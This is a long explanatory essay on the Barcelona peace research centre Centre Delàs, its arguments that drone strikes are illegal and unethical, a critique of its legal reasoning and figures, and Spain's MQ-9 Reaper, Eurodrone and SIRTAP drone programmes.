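# Centre Delàs d'Estudis per la Pau on armed drones and Spain's drone programmes

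## What is Centre Delàs, and what has it published on armed drones?

Centre Delàs d'Estudis per la Pau is a peace research centre in Barcelona. Its researchers study military spending, the arms industry and the arms trade, and they campaign for disarmament. Their work covers armed drones, which are aircraft that carry and fire weapons with no crew on board. In the centre's Report 23, *Drones militares*, Calvo, Escoda and colleagues (2014) called for a ban on developing armed drones. Since 2019 the centre has dealt with them alongside autonomous weapons, which pick and attack their own targets once someone has switched them on. Spain has bought or is developing large military drones: the American MQ-9 Reaper, the Eurodrone and SIRTAP.

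### The centre and its people

Justícia i Pau, a Catholic social justice organisation, set up Centre Delàs in 1999. The centre grew out of a campaign against the arms trade that began in 1988, according to *Our members*, a directory kept by IANSA, an international network against small arms. It is named after Josep Manuel Delàs. He had been an army reserve commander before chairing Justícia i Pau in Girona, according to *Centre d Estudis per la Pau J M Delàs*, an entry on the International Peace Bureau's website. He had also belonged to the Democratic Military Union, a clandestine group of officers opposed to the Franco dictatorship.

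Centre Delàs was still tied to Justícia i Pau in 2014. Report 23 has both names on its title page and gives Justícia i Pau's address. Soon afterwards, the reserve general Piris Laespada presented the report to his readers in *Los drones* and called the centre part of Justícia i Pau. IANSA and IPB both now describe the centre as independent, and IPB says it has 40 individual members.

*La necesidad y la posibilidad de prohibir las armas explosivas*, one of the centre's later reports, by Farrés, Brunet and colleagues, acknowledges funding from the town council of Sant Cugat del Vallès, near Barcelona. The council paid for a research project whose Catalan title states a campaigning aim, to "stop" explosive, nuclear and lethal autonomous weapons. This grant alone doesn't show how the centre pays for the rest of its work.

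The centre also belongs to Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign for a ban on autonomous weapons. Tica Font, one of the centre's founders, told Xarxanet, a Catalan news site for non-profits, that the centre takes part in international debates and also campaigns in universities, especially in law and computer engineering faculties. She said it sometimes meets members of parliament's defence committee and tries to maintain a relationship with the Spanish ambassador who handles the issue.

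In Brussels on 7 April 2016, a network of civil society groups adopted a Call to Action on armed drones. The European Forum on Armed Drones (2020) lists two dozen organisations that ratified it, including PAX, Drone Wars UK and Amnesty International, but not Centre Delàs, although the membership may have changed since. Its demands also differ from those of Centre Delàs. The forum wants European governments to publish their policies, investigate deaths, stay out of other countries' unlawful strikes and tighten export controls, but it doesn't ask for a ban.

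Jordi Calvo, listed as first author on Report 23, had already written about drones in the Catalan press. Font, an expert in defence economics and the arms trade, has written several of the later texts. Pere Brunet, a retired professor at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya, covers the technology. Pere Ortega, another of the centre's researchers, is not named on any of the drone publications described below.

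### How a drone works

Official texts call a drone a UAV (unmanned aerial vehicle), a UAS (unmanned aircraft system) or an RPAS (remotely piloted aircraft system). The last two terms also include the ground equipment. All three cover aircraft that fly with nobody on board, by remote control or by a programme, from quadcopters that fit in a backpack to machines the size of a business jet. The Reaper and the Eurodrone are MALE (medium altitude, long endurance) drones. Calvo and colleagues say the Reaper can stay in the air for 24 hours.

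Font (2020) explains how the Reaper operates. The aircraft carries ordinary and infrared cameras and a laser that guides its missiles. It usually flies from a base fairly close to its target, where, as Calvo and colleagues add, a local team handles take-off, landing, munitions and maintenance. The crew flying the mission can be on another continent, for instance at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. The pilot steers from a console in a ground control station, beside a sensor operator who points the cameras and holds the laser on the target. They receive pictures and send commands by satellite.

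Font puts the delay from that detour at 1.2 seconds. In an account that Piris Laespada reprints, a Spanish marine officer who worked with an American drone in Afghanistan remembered a delay of four or five seconds at most. His account also shows how many people can be involved in firing one missile. Insurgents were firing on an Afghan police post, and the officer asked the drone's crew to take a look. The crew found three firing positions in the undergrowth and passed him the coordinates of one. Before the crew fired, he checked the risk to friendly troops and civilians, asked for a Hellfire missile and sought authorisation from the command centre.

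### Surveillance, armed and autonomous

Arguments about drones often slide between machines that have little in common except the missing pilot.

Surveillance drones are used for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR). They carry cameras and no weapons, but they can still help to kill people. Calvo and colleagues write that in 1996 Israel used reconnaissance drones over Lebanon to guide crewed fighter-bombers to their targets. An essay published by the International Catalan Institute for Peace (ICIP) classes this as a "secondary" military use, and argues that a drone's data can contribute to an attack only to the same extent as data from a crewed surveillance plane such as AWACS.

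An armed drone fires its own weapons, but a person gives the order. The drone in the marine officer's story arrived with two 500-pound bombs and four missiles. It released one bomb and three missiles that night, each after a person requested it.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. *Inteligencia artificial y armas autónomas* (Font, 2024) divides an attack into five tasks: searching for possible targets, selecting one, tracking it, deciding to attack, and attacking. The critical tasks are selecting the target and deciding to attack, which soldiers do in conventional systems. In an autonomous weapon, no human supervises any of the five. Flying is not one of these tasks, so a drone isn't an autonomous weapon just because it can follow a programmed route on its own.

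Font also distinguishes autonomous systems from automated ones. Some warships have guns that shoot down incoming missiles on their own, and South Korea and Israel use sentry turrets that can fire at intruders without a human order. She calls these automated because they follow fixed rules and an engineer can work out afterwards what failed. She reserves "autonomous" for systems built on deep learning, software that derives its behaviour from huge amounts of data and whose mistakes nobody can trace to a particular part.

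The contrast is useful, but it doesn't classify every weapon clearly. If the test is whether a human picks the target, a turret that fires by itself would seem to qualify as autonomous, whatever software it runs. Font presents loitering munitions, or "kamikaze drones", which wait above an area until a target turns up, as a class of autonomous weapon that already exists. But she also says that a human operator stays involved throughout and decides whether to attack. By her own five tasks, a munition used that way is under human control.

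### The publications

The centre's researchers wrote about drones in newspapers before they wrote a report on them. The bibliography of Report 23 lists two articles by Calvo, one in *El Punt-Avui* in 2011, titled roughly "Waging war without a hair out of place", and one in *Ara* in 2013 about "the video-game wars of the 21st century". In 2014, Anna Escoda wrote a piece for the centre's website on armed drones as "an expanding reality", and Gabriela Serra wrote a post on an *El País* blog about drones as a controversial and growing business. Judging by their titles, these pieces already covered the report's two main themes, how easy killing becomes at a distance and how much money there is in drones. The report's subtitle, "the video-game war with real victims", is almost identical to a 2013 headline in the newspaper *Público*.

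Calvo, Escoda and Serra then wrote Report 23 with Carles Blanco. They examined what armed drones would mean for the conflicts of this century, covering the history, strikes, industry, law and ethics. They concluded that targeted killing by drone, meaning the planned killing of people selected in advance and not in custody, is illegal, and that attacking by drone is unethical in any case. They wrote that banning the weapon's development was the only way to stop it. The cover is dated March 2014, but some of the web sources have access dates as late as 12 May, so the text must have been finished a little later than the cover date.

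The authors said they were addressing only armed drones. Piris Laespada, however, reported that the centre wanted to prohibit the military use of unmanned aircraft, which would include surveillance drones. The authors were themselves unclear about the human role in drone strikes. In their introduction they ask who is responsible for a bombing "without direct human intervention", yet later they describe a person pulling the trigger from 10,000 kilometres away.

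Report 39, *Nuevas armas contra la ética y las personas* ("New weapons against ethics and people"), came out in 2019 with the subtitle "Armed drones and autonomous drones". Joaquín Rodríguez, Xavi Mojal, Font and Brunet wrote it. Font cites it for the view that autonomous weapons could operate outside narrow limits of time and place and learn to adapt as their surroundings change.

In February 2020 Font wrote in *Público* about the American drone strike that killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani outside Baghdad airport on 3 January. She called the killing an extrajudicial execution and described a kind of war in which soldiers run no risk of dying but civilians do. She did not call for a ban in the article, but she warned that weapons with artificial intelligence would force a rethink of what war is and of what remains of the Geneva Conventions.

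Drones have caused more casualties than any other weapon in the full-scale war in Ukraine, according to Clapp (2025), in *Military drone systems in the EU and global context*, a European Parliament briefing. Font's main text from this period is about autonomy more than piloted aircraft. She asks whether it is acceptable to use military systems that act without supervision, and tests them against international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. She calls for a ban on any autonomous weapon that is inherently unable to tell civilians from combatants. In 2020 she had described Reaper operators finishing a shift and going home to dinner with their children, and she reuses this image in the later article for a soldier who supervises autonomous weapons.

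Two other texts address drones indirectly. Brunet Crosa's *Els sistemes tecnològics a les guerres i als conflictes actuals* surveys military robots, drones, lethal autonomous systems and cyberwar, and ends with ethical reflections and proposals. In the centre's Report 57, Farrés and colleagues examine the precision of old and new explosive weapons and argue for a ban on them.

The centre's position on drones with human pilots is less clear now than in 2014, when it said there shouldn't be armed drones, whether or not a human pressed the button. Font later told Xarxanet, describing the debate at the United Nations, "No one says there can't be armed drones", and added that a human should always press the button. She may have been summarising other people's positions. The ban that Stop Killer Robots seeks also would not cover a Reaper with a human pilot.

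### Working from documents

The centre does desk research. Report 23 draws on groups that count drone strikes, chiefly the New America Foundation and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. It also uses Amnesty International's work, United Nations and US government documents, a directory of Spanish defence companies, and the English-language and Spanish press. It mentions no interviews or fieldwork by its authors. Its account of daily life under drones in Pakistan relies on a study by the law schools of Stanford and New York University.

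In a paper on Spanish military spending, Centre Delàs (2025) starts from the government's total of 33,123 million euros, or 2% of GDP, and argues that it still leaves out some military items. This kind of work is easy to check because the starting figures are public, but checking them doesn't resolve the disagreement over which items count as military.

Much of the record on drone strikes is secret. For American strikes in Pakistan under George W. Bush, Calvo and colleagues give two totals, 45 from the New America Foundation and 52 from the Bureau, and cannot determine which is right. For Britain, they reproduce a Drone Wars UK count of 248 strikes up to the end of February 2012. Royal Air Force reports covered only 98 of these and gave no details for 18 of the 98. Dorsey and Amaral (2021), in a paper for the think tank Chatham House, complain more generally that governments publish too little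 about their use of drones. A company directory can establish that Saft makes batteries for drones, among many other things, but not whether any of those batteries ended up in an armed drone.

Calvo and colleagues also make errors with figures taken from other sources. They print a table of the "main armed drones by country" and conclude from it that the United States has more than 600. The American rows add up to 679, but 272 of those aircraft are Shadows, which they describe one page earlier as unarmed surveillance drones. Without the Shadows the total is 407, which still includes 27 Global Hawks, also unarmed. One of the table's sources was a *Guardian* list of who owns drones of any kind. Elsewhere they put the American fleet of Predators, the Reaper's smaller predecessor, at more than 7,000, although their table lists 172. They also write that at least 30% of the people killed by drones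 are civilians, crediting the figure only to "other calculations", but state it as fact in the margin of the same page.

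## Why does the centre say killing by drone is illegal and wrong?

In Report 23, Calvo and colleagues argue that American drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia were illegal, and that attacking anyone by drone is wrong whether or not it is legal. Their legal argument is about targeted killing, and most of it would apply equally to a missile from a crewed jet. They object ethically to the drone itself, mainly because of the distance between the operator and the person killed.

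A strike in February 2002 illustrates the centre's concerns. In what the centre describes as the CIA's first targeted killing by drone, a missile killed three men near Zhawar Kili in Afghanistan. Some reports suggested the CIA thought one of them was as tall as Osama bin Laden. The Pentagon called the target appropriate but admitted it didn't know exactly who had died. According to later reports, the men were local civilians collecting scrap metal.

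### Was the United States at war?

In a war, soldiers may kill enemy fighters without warning, arrest or trial, but outside a war a state may kill only to protect life, and only when no lesser means would work. Calvo and colleagues therefore consider three possible legal bases for the strikes: an international armed conflict, a non-international one, and the exceptions to the ban on using force in another country.

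The US drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia were clearly not part of an international armed conflict. Under the Geneva Conventions of 1949, that category covers only declared wars and fighting between states, and the United States was not fighting any of those states.

A non-international armed conflict is fought between a state and an organised armed group. The centre says the group must have enough structure for outsiders to identify its members, and the means to attack a government. The state must fight it with regular forces, the Geneva Conventions must apply, and the UN Security Council or General Assembly must have discussed the conflict. The violence must also be fairly intense and continue over time. The centre sees three obstacles to treating the US drone strikes as part of such a conflict: the United States had neither signed nor ratified Additional Protocol II, a 1977 treaty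 on these conflicts; the CIA carried out the strikes, not the armed forces; and the groups it targeted attacked only sporadically.

The claim about the treaty is half wrong. The United States signed it in 1977, according to a draft announcement in the National Security Archive (1986). President Ronald Reagan asked the Senate to consent to ratification in a message held by the Reagan Library (1987), but the United States still hadn't ratified the Protocol when Report 23 came out. A signature alone does not make a state a party, so Report 23 is right that the Protocol didn't bind the United States as a treaty.

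Their conclusion still doesn't follow. Protocol II protects people caught up in a war, and whether a state has ratified it doesn't determine whether there is a war. Reagan called the Protocol "essentially an expansion" of rules already in the 1949 Conventions, to which the United States was a party. The core of those rules is Common Article 3, which forbids the murder and cruel treatment of people taking no active part in the fighting. It applies in any non-international armed conflict, even if the state involved hasn't ratified the Protocol. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), the US Supreme Court applied it to the conflict with al-Qaeda.

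The point about the CIA has a similar weakness, because a war is still a war when a civilian agency fights it. The sporadic nature of the violence is the more serious obstacle to calling it a war. Jaume Saura, a professor of international law at the University of Barcelona, reached the same conclusion about Pakistan in *Drones* (2014), an issue of the magazine of the Catalan peace institute ICIP. He accepted that Afghanistan might count as an armed conflict but saw none inside Pakistan, where about 80% of American drone strikes had taken place.

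Calvo and colleagues, however, consider only the armed groups' violence. Their figures for US violence include 376 CIA strikes in Pakistan's tribal areas between 2004 and 2013, or about three a month, and 874 deaths in Pakistan in 2010 alone. An American lawyer would want to count this violence too when judging whether the fighting is intense enough to be a war, but a state could then create its own legal justification by bombing more.

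### Consent and self-defence

The UN Charter forbids states from using force against each other. Calvo and colleagues discuss two exceptions. The first applies when the state where the strike takes place consents to it or, they add, is unable to deal with the threat itself. The second applies when the attacking state is defending itself.

The centre discusses consent only in the case of Pakistan. It mentions the theory that the American and Pakistani governments had a tacit agreement, but counters it with prime minister Nawaz Sharif's condemnation of the strikes and a Peshawar court's ruling of 11 April 2013 that they were a war crime. This is good evidence of public opposition, but the government could still have consented privately. The centre itself recounts that the Pakistani army denied any American involvement when a missile killed the Taliban commander Nek Muhammad in June 2004.

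They don't examine whether Yemen or Somalia consented to drone strikes. But their list of American drone bases includes al-Anad in Yemen, used for surveillance and for finding al-Qaeda targets, and they say that host countries approved the bases. Approving a base doesn't amount to consenting to killings, but it makes Yemen a different case from Pakistan.

Their argument on self-defence relies on a judgment of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, which they misreport. They write that in the dispute between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, the Court denied that a state could use force in self-defence against a non-state group. Uganda had justified sending troops into Congo by pointing to attacks by the ADF, a rebel group. In *Case Concerning Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005), the judges found no satisfactory proof that the Congolese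 government was involved in those attacks, so Uganda had no right of self-defence against Congo. The judges said they had "no need to respond" on whether self-defence covers large-scale attacks by irregular forces.

One judge, Kooijmans, did answer that question in *Separate opinion of Judge Kooijmans*. He concluded that Uganda had a right to defend itself against the irregulars, but that its operations stopped being necessary and proportionate after 1 September 1998. The Court also took no position on using force against an imminent attack, because Uganda hadn't relied on that argument. Calvo and colleagues consider such anticipatory self-defence contrary to the traditional rule.

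So the judgment still allows a defence that they thought it had ruled out. The United States would still have to show that each strike was necessary and proportionate, which is hard when nobody knows the target's name.

Saura takes a stricter view of self-defence than the Court did. In the ICIP magazine he accepts it only against a past or imminent armed attack attributable to a state, and says the "war on terror" met none of the conditions. If the American argument were right, he says, the CIA's drone operators would be taking a direct part in a war, so their enemies could lawfully attack them, even on the drive home from work. Captured terrorists would also have to be treated as prisoners of war. The first consequence is awkward for the US government, but the second is doubtful, since prisoner-of-war status belongs to wars between states.

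### Killing without trial

Because Calvo and colleagues see no war and no valid exception, they judge the strikes under human rights law. Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which binds the United States, forbids arbitrary killing. They say a state may use lethal force against someone only if it is the sole way to protect life and capture is impossible. A strike that fails this test is an extrajudicial execution, which is how they classify the American strikes up to 2014.

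On 3 November 2002 an American drone killed six men in a vehicle in Yemen, including a suspected planner of the 2000 attack on the warship USS *Cole*. In January 2003 the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions called the strike a clear case of extrajudicial execution. In the margin of their report, Calvo and colleagues extend that finding to drone strikes in general, although the rapporteur had judged only this one.

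The centre objects to signature strikes whether or not there was a war. It says that under George W. Bush the CIA targeted individuals it had information about, and that under Barack Obama the agency also attacked people whose behaviour matched a pattern, using secret criteria. Even in war, an attacker may target civilians only while they take a direct part in hostilities, which the centre would limit to fighting or giving explicit, direct support to those who fight. Men who merely look like militants don't meet that standard.

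Saura's account of the law is more permissive. He explains that, under the Red Cross's interpretation, a civilian with a continuous combat function in a non-international conflict is a lawful target at any time, even away from the fighting. But the attacker still needs evidence about what the person does. He calls signature strikes war crimes in an armed conflict and crimes against humanity in peacetime. He says the same of "follow-up" strikes on people who help the victims of a first attack or attend their funerals.

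### What the strike figures could show

Calvo and colleagues had strong evidence that the campaign had grown. They report 292 strikes in Pakistan in Obama's first three and a half years, compared with roughly 50 under Bush. Their evidence about who had died was weaker. Estimates of the share of successful strikes ran from 6% to 99%, depending on whom the person counting treated as a combatant. These estimates are little help in judging how well drones work, but they show how much a government can improve its record by counting the dead as militants.

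Their unsourced figure of at least 30% civilian dead is close to one that the political scientist Pere Vilanova gave in the ICIP magazine. He wrote that drones had killed 3,460 people in Pakistan from 2004 to 2013, and that Pakistani sources considered at least 35% of them innocent civilians. That would be about 1,200 people. These are historical estimates for one campaign, and we can't tell from either percentage what would have happened if crewed aircraft had carried out the same attacks.

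Calvo and colleagues overcount the American fleet. Their total of more than 600 armed drones includes the unarmed Shadows. They also say the fleet has 18 types, but the 18 American rows in their table list the Predator and the Reaper three times each, once for every branch that flew them. Without the repeats there are 13 models, or 11 if variants of the same aircraft count together. They name the Predator and the Reaper as the two main lethal drones, and these come to only 269 aircraft. The inflated total doesn't affect the argument about illegal killing, but it more than doubles the size of the arsenal they wanted to stop.

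### Distance and empathy

The authors begin their ethical case with a remark usually credited to the Confederate general Robert E. Lee, that it is good that war is so terrible, because otherwise people would grow fond of it. They argue that drones remove the horror for one side. The operator may sit more than 10,000 kilometres from the victim and see them only as an image on a computer screen. They say that at that distance compassion gives way to insensitivity and there is no room for second thoughts.

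They find some support among soldiers. An American military chaplain, Keith Shurtleff, warned that troops who see enemies as points of light on a screen may lose the restraint that the horror of war provides. When the Pentagon announced a medal for drone operators in February 2013, the main American veterans' association objected so strongly that the defence secretary withdrew the plan. The veterans, though, were concerned about the prestige of medals earned in combat rather than the fate of people on the ground.

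But Calvo and colleagues also report that 46% of drone operators had received psychological help. They attribute this to empathy, because operators watch a person for a long time, remember scenes from that person's daily life and then confirm the death. A few pages later they conclude that a drone's victims arouse no empathy at all, though the two claims can't both be true of the same operators.

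The report gives no source for the 46%, and a need for psychological help doesn't prove empathy, since long shifts or isolation could also contribute. But if its explanation is right, the camera can make an operator feel closer to the victim than a fast-jet pilot does. Distance may harden some operators and distress others, but the report has no evidence on which is more common, or on whether distressed operators fire less often.

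The centre also argues that, whatever drone operators feel, governments may choose force more readily with drones. Governments that fight far away have to explain their soldiers' deaths to voters, and using drones avoids those deaths. The increase under Obama fits this prediction but doesn't prove it. Without drones, his administration might have sent crewed aircraft or commandos, or done nothing, and the centre doesn't try to work out which.

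### Strawser's defence of drones

By contrast, the American philosopher Bradley Strawser concluded from the same facts that using drones was a moral obligation. Calvo and colleagues summarise his position from a 2012 article in the *Guardian*. He argued that drones spare the attacker's crew from risk and, because they are more precise, kill fewer bystanders, though they still kill some. They also cost less than conventional warplanes, and the government could spend the savings on social justice.

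In reply, the centre quotes the lawyer Geoffrey Robertson, who called many drone killings summary executions that denied people the presumption of innocence and a fair trial. It adds that drones don't win wars or liberate territory. New leaders replace those killed, civilians keep dying, and the survivors' anger brings in recruits.

This doesn't really answer Strawser, whose argument is about the choice of weapon. He says that if an attack is justified, the attacker should use the means that endangers the fewest people. Calvo and colleagues reply that the attacks were not justified. If so, they would be wrong whether carried out by a drone or a crewed bomber. Calvo and colleagues also concede much of his practical case when they conclude that drones are cheaper than conventional warplanes and keep crews out of danger.

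Some of the centre's objections apply to crewed aircraft too. Killing without trial, choosing victims by their behaviour and bombing a country without its consent would be equally wrong with a missile from an F-16. ICIP's Saura says explicitly that whether a killing is legal doesn't depend on the means. Distance isn't peculiar to drones either, and the centre's authors place them at the end of a history of long-range killing that began with the bow.

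Two objections concern the drone itself. One is that the attacker puts no crew in danger, which makes each strike less risky politically. A cruise missile also puts no crew in danger, but it can't circle for a day waiting for someone to appear.

The other is the effect of constant circling on the people below. In the Stanford and New York University study that Calvo and colleagues rely on, residents of Pakistan's tribal areas described terror at the sound of a drone, trouble sleeping and constant dread of an attack. They avoided gatherings, including the *jirga*, the assembly in which Pashtun communities settle matters by consensus. Because drones sometimes struck the same place again, aid organisations waited six hours before going in. A jet could also strike twice, but people live under armed drones day and night because a drone can stay in the air for so long. Strawser's three points,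 as Calvo and colleagues report them, don't address that harm.

### How precise is a drone?

The centre returned to Strawser's claim about precision eight years later, without naming him. In *The Need and Possibility of Banning Explosive Weapons*, the centre's Report 57, Farrés, Brunet and colleagues (2022) accept that drones are technically as precise as guided bombs. Engineers measure precision as the radius within which half the bombs land, which is 6 to 30 metres for guided bombs.

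The report's main contribution is a broader measure called aggregate precision. It includes faulty intelligence and mistakes about where the target is, who is there and what those people are doing, since a missile can hit the house its operator chose and still kill the wrong family.

The centre illustrates this with 12 strikes from Azmat Khan's investigation of Pentagon records for the *New York Times*, which killed 264 civilians by its figures. In Ramadi, Iraq, in 2015, an attack aimed at a man carrying an "unknown heavy object", which was in fact a child, killed two people. In Tokhar, Syria, in 2016, 120 civilians died in houses that the attackers had wrongly identified as belonging to Islamic State. The centre blames only one of the 12 cases on a technical fault in the weapon. These are selected cases, so they can't give an error rate, but they show why a small blast radius doesn't guarantee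 few civilian deaths.

Farrés and colleagues don't show that drones are worse than other aircraft. Khan investigated American airstrikes in general, and Farrés and colleagues don't separate drone strikes from the rest. One of their cases, the attack that killed ten members of a family in Kabul, was certainly a drone strike, but they date it to August 2017 instead of August 2021. In a separate table, they rate remote-controlled drones worse than guided bombs at identifying targets and understanding the context. They give these ratings in words, with no measurements to support them. An operator who has watched a house for hours might well know more about it than a pilot who has just arrived.

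The authors also think it "quite possible" that robotic weapons will kill more civilians than conventional ones, because low-risk wars are easier to start. That could be true even if every strike were more precise. Testing it would require a count of wars and strikes, which they don't provide.

### Ban them or restrict them?

Calvo and colleagues wanted to stop armed drones before they became common. They expected annual production to exceed 10 billion dollars within a decade, and they predicted that governments would then rewrite international law to make drone strikes legal. They thought only a ban on development would work because so much money and political advantage was at stake.

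A month before the date on their report's cover, ICIP's president, Rafael Grasa, had recommended that campaigners pursue a more modest aim for the time being, restricting the use of drones rather than eliminating them. He suggested a moratorium while research continued, and possibly a new protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that limits particular arms. He also wanted alliances that included sceptical military officers. He pointed out that drones were not always weapons and that armed ones were not necessarily illegal. Saura would have limited armed drones to use in real armed conflicts, against legitimate enemy combatants.

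Grasa's approach fits the legal evidence better. If the wrong is killing suspects without trial, the obvious remedy is to prohibit that, whatever aircraft carries the missile. A ban on development would also have to distinguish armed drones from surveillance drones, even though the same airframe can often be used for either.

But restrictions on use are only as good as outsiders' ability to check them. In 2010 the State Department's legal adviser, Harold Koh, called American procedures for identifying targets robust, while the CIA kept its criteria secret. A government that secretly judges its own compliance can carry on much as before. Under a total ban, any drone strike would be a visible breach, and nobody would need to prove who the victims were. Calvo and colleagues could have made this argument against Grasa. They list Saura's article from the same magazine in their bibliography, but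 they don't discuss restriction as an alternative.

Saura doubts that armed drones are inherently unlawful, because they are not indiscriminate by nature and do not necessarily cause needless suffering. Farrés and colleagues explain that few weapons count as indiscriminate by nature, because someone has to prove that they could never be used discriminately. Precision-guided missiles are not among them. States can still ban a weapon by treaty because of the harm it does in practice, as many did with anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008.

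In Report 57, the centre takes this approach to a different category of weapon. It wants a ban on explosive weapons, old or new, because of the harm they do to civilians in towns and cities. The ban would cover a Hellfire missile whether it was fired from a Reaper drone or a crewed helicopter.

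## Which drones is Spain acquiring, and will they be armed?

Spain has four MQ-9 Reapers in service, has ordered 27 SIRTAPs and plans to buy 12 Eurodrones. It bought the Reapers unarmed, but has since bought Hellfire missiles for them and expects the first armed capability around the end of 2026. The Eurodrone and SIRTAP, both still in development, have attachment points under the wings that could carry weapons, though Spain doesn't appear to have ordered weapons for either.

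### MQ-9 Reaper

The defence ministry chose the Reaper in August 2015. It budgeted 171 million euros over five years for four aircraft and two ground stations, according to AFP's *Spain to buy four US surveillance drones* (2015). European companies made nothing comparable at the time. AFP reported that Spain wanted only the unarmed version. The supplier was the American company General Atomics, with the Spanish engineering firm Sener as its partner. Spain bought the aircraft through the US government, according to Shephard Media's *Spain orders MQ-9 Predator*, and its armed forces call them Predator Bs.

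The first Reaper arrived in December 2019, unarmed but with a kit for attaching weapons. The aircraft belong to 233 Squadron at Talavera la Real, near Badajoz. They can film from as high as 50,000 feet, according to the ministry's magazine, Revista Española de Defensa (2020).

In July 2025 a Reaper flew its first mission in Spain's standing surveillance and deterrence operations, according to the Defence Staff's *First mission of MQ-9 predator b* (2025). It supported Sea Guardian, a NATO maritime security operation in the Mediterranean. The crew flew the aircraft from Talavera, and a team of analysts worked on the images.

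Arming the Reapers has taken longer than the Spanish press expected. In August 2021 a headline on the news site Defensa.com described them as practically ready to use weapons. Almost two years later, *Incremento de capacidades en la FLOAN* (Torres Fernández del Campo and Rodríguez Moreno, 2023), an article in the Spanish Navy's review, reported that the Reaper still had no attack capability.

The cabinet approved the purchase and integration of Hellfire missiles on 14 November 2023, according to MirageC14's *Spanish Government Authorizes Weapon Integration for Air Force Drones* (2023). The contract was estimated at 13.4 million euros, and the government said the missiles would help support and protect military units and personnel during operations. Spain then bought the missiles, according to Arias Borque's *El Gobierno destina 40 millones a los sistemas no tripulados Predator B* (2026).

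In September 2026 the outgoing commander at Talavera, Colonel Daniel Fernández de Bobadilla, said the Predators would begin to acquire the capability to launch weapons at the end of the year or early in 2027. The process would take months because engineers had to modify and test the aircraft. He gave deterrence as the reason, citing insecurity in Europe, according to Región Digital's *Incorporar capacidad lanzamiento armamento en Predator, entre retos Base Aérea de Talavera* (2026). A month later the cabinet authorised another 20 million euros for spare parts. Arias Borque's account of that decision mentions only surveillance as the purpose.

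### Eurodrone

The Reaper was meant to fill a gap until the Eurodrone arrived. According to Aviacionline, Germany, France, Italy and Spain set up the Eurodrone programme and contracted it through OCCAR, a European organisation that manages joint arms projects. The main companies were Airbus, Dassault Aviation of France and Leonardo of Italy.

The Spanish cabinet authorised spending on the programme on 25 January 2022, according to Ministerio de Hacienda's *Acuerdo por el que se adquieren compromisos de gasto para el desarrollo* (2022). The technology site Xataka put Spain's investment at 1,900 million euros, or about 158 million for each of the 12 aircraft, though this also covers Spain's share of the development. In December 2022 the government authorised a loan of 1,429 million euros to Airbus to finance Spanish participation until 2028, according to Ministerio de Industria, Comercio y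 Turismo's *El Gobierno autoriza conceder dos préstamos a Airbus de 2.137 M€* (2022). Both sums fund the same programme, so adding them could count some of the money twice.

Spain planned to buy 12 Eurodrones, in four systems of three aircraft each. Germany wanted 21 aircraft, Italy 15 and France 12, according to *The capabilities of the Eurodrone, a large unmanned plane* (2025), an article on the Spanish blog Contando Estrelas. With a wingspan of 26 metres, the Eurodrone would be larger than the Reaper. It would fly for more than 40 hours and carry up to 2.3 tonnes. In 2025 the companies developing it expected a first flight in 2027 and deliveries from 2028.

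Those dates predate the programme's troubles in 2026. France and Germany abandoned a joint fighter jet on 8 June 2026 because Airbus and Dassault couldn't agree on how to build it (AFP, *France, Germany abandon joint fighter jet project*, 2026). Within days, the German broadcaster ntv reported that the two companies were also in dispute over the Eurodrone, and linked this to French budget cuts (*Airbus und Dassault sollen auch bei Drohnenprojekt streiten*, 2026). Dassault's chief executive, Eric Trappier, accused Airbus of trying to exclude his company (Singsit, *Dassault Aviation confirms dispute with Airbus over Eurodrone project*, 2026).

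France had left the programme by November. Germany now needs almost 800 million euros more than planned, partly because of the French withdrawal and partly because of further design work, according to Karaiosifidis (2026), in *Eurodrone*. We can't infer from the German figure what Spain will have to pay.

Airbus describes the Eurodrone's main role as intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance. The aircraft will have four weapon mounts under its wings, and an Airbus promotional video also included anti-ship and anti-submarine warfare. An aircraft can contribute to both by finding targets for others to attack, so the video doesn't establish that any customer will arm it. Torres Fernández del Campo and Rodríguez Moreno saw the Eurodrone as a way to strengthen Spain's armed drone force. They were making a professional argument, however, and Spain doesn't seem to have publicly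 decided whether to arm the aircraft.

### SIRTAP

SIRTAP, a Spanish acronym for "high-performance tactical RPAS", is smaller than the other two aircraft, and Spain is developing it alone. The ministry and Airbus signed the contract on 29 November 2023, according to Revista Española de Defensa's *Nuevos ojos electrónicos en vuelo* (2024). It covers nine systems, each with three aircraft and a ground station, plus two simulators. The magazine gives the price as 500 million euros, while Defence Industry Europe's *Spain to acquire SIRTAP drones for nearly EUR 600 million* gives about 595 million for the contract the cabinet had approved earlier.

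The aircraft has a wingspan of 11 metres and should be able to fly for up to 20 hours with a payload of 150 kilos. The Army and the Air Force will both use it. In the Army it will replace six Israeli-made Searchers, a model the Army first bought in 2007. Its official task includes target acquisition, which means locating targets for others to attack.

The ministry expected a first flight in 2025, the first complete system in 2027 and the last in 2030. By June 2025 Airbus had finished assembling the prototype and still hoped to fly it that year from a test centre in Huelva (Airbus, 2025). By December it hadn't moved the prototype there, according to Army Recognition. It isn't clear whether SIRTAP has flown since. Abigail Calvo (2026) reports in *La obra para recibir al súper dron de Airbus arranca* that building work to receive the aircraft began at the León air base in October 2026, but that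 the Air Force hadn't advertised the posts for its operators.

Several signs suggest that SIRTAP could become an armed drone, but they don't show that Spain has ordered weapons for it. The award notice in BOE (2023), Spain's official gazette, lists the purchase under the procurement code for unmanned combat aircraft, but describes the contract only as nine SIRTAP systems. An Airbus brochure offers armed reconnaissance as a "growth capability", separate from the standard surveillance equipment. According to The Aviationist (2025), SIRTAP could carry guided weapons on four underwing mounts.

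El Cronista published the most definite but least reliable report. It said the defence ministry had confirmed an armed, longer-range version of SIRTAP for the Army, to enter service before 2030, but it named no official document or weapon. With a 150-kilo payload, SIRTAP could carry only light weapons, and fewer of them if it also carried its full set of sensors.

### The centre's industrial argument

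Report 23 came out before Spain chose the Reaper or ordered either of the other aircraft, so its criticism of the Spanish industry is general. Calvo and colleagues argued that drones were a business opportunity that would revive the arms industry, helped by civilian uses that the public would easily accept. They also argued that once companies had enough money at stake, governments would find it harder to turn back and face more pressure to buy and use the aircraft.

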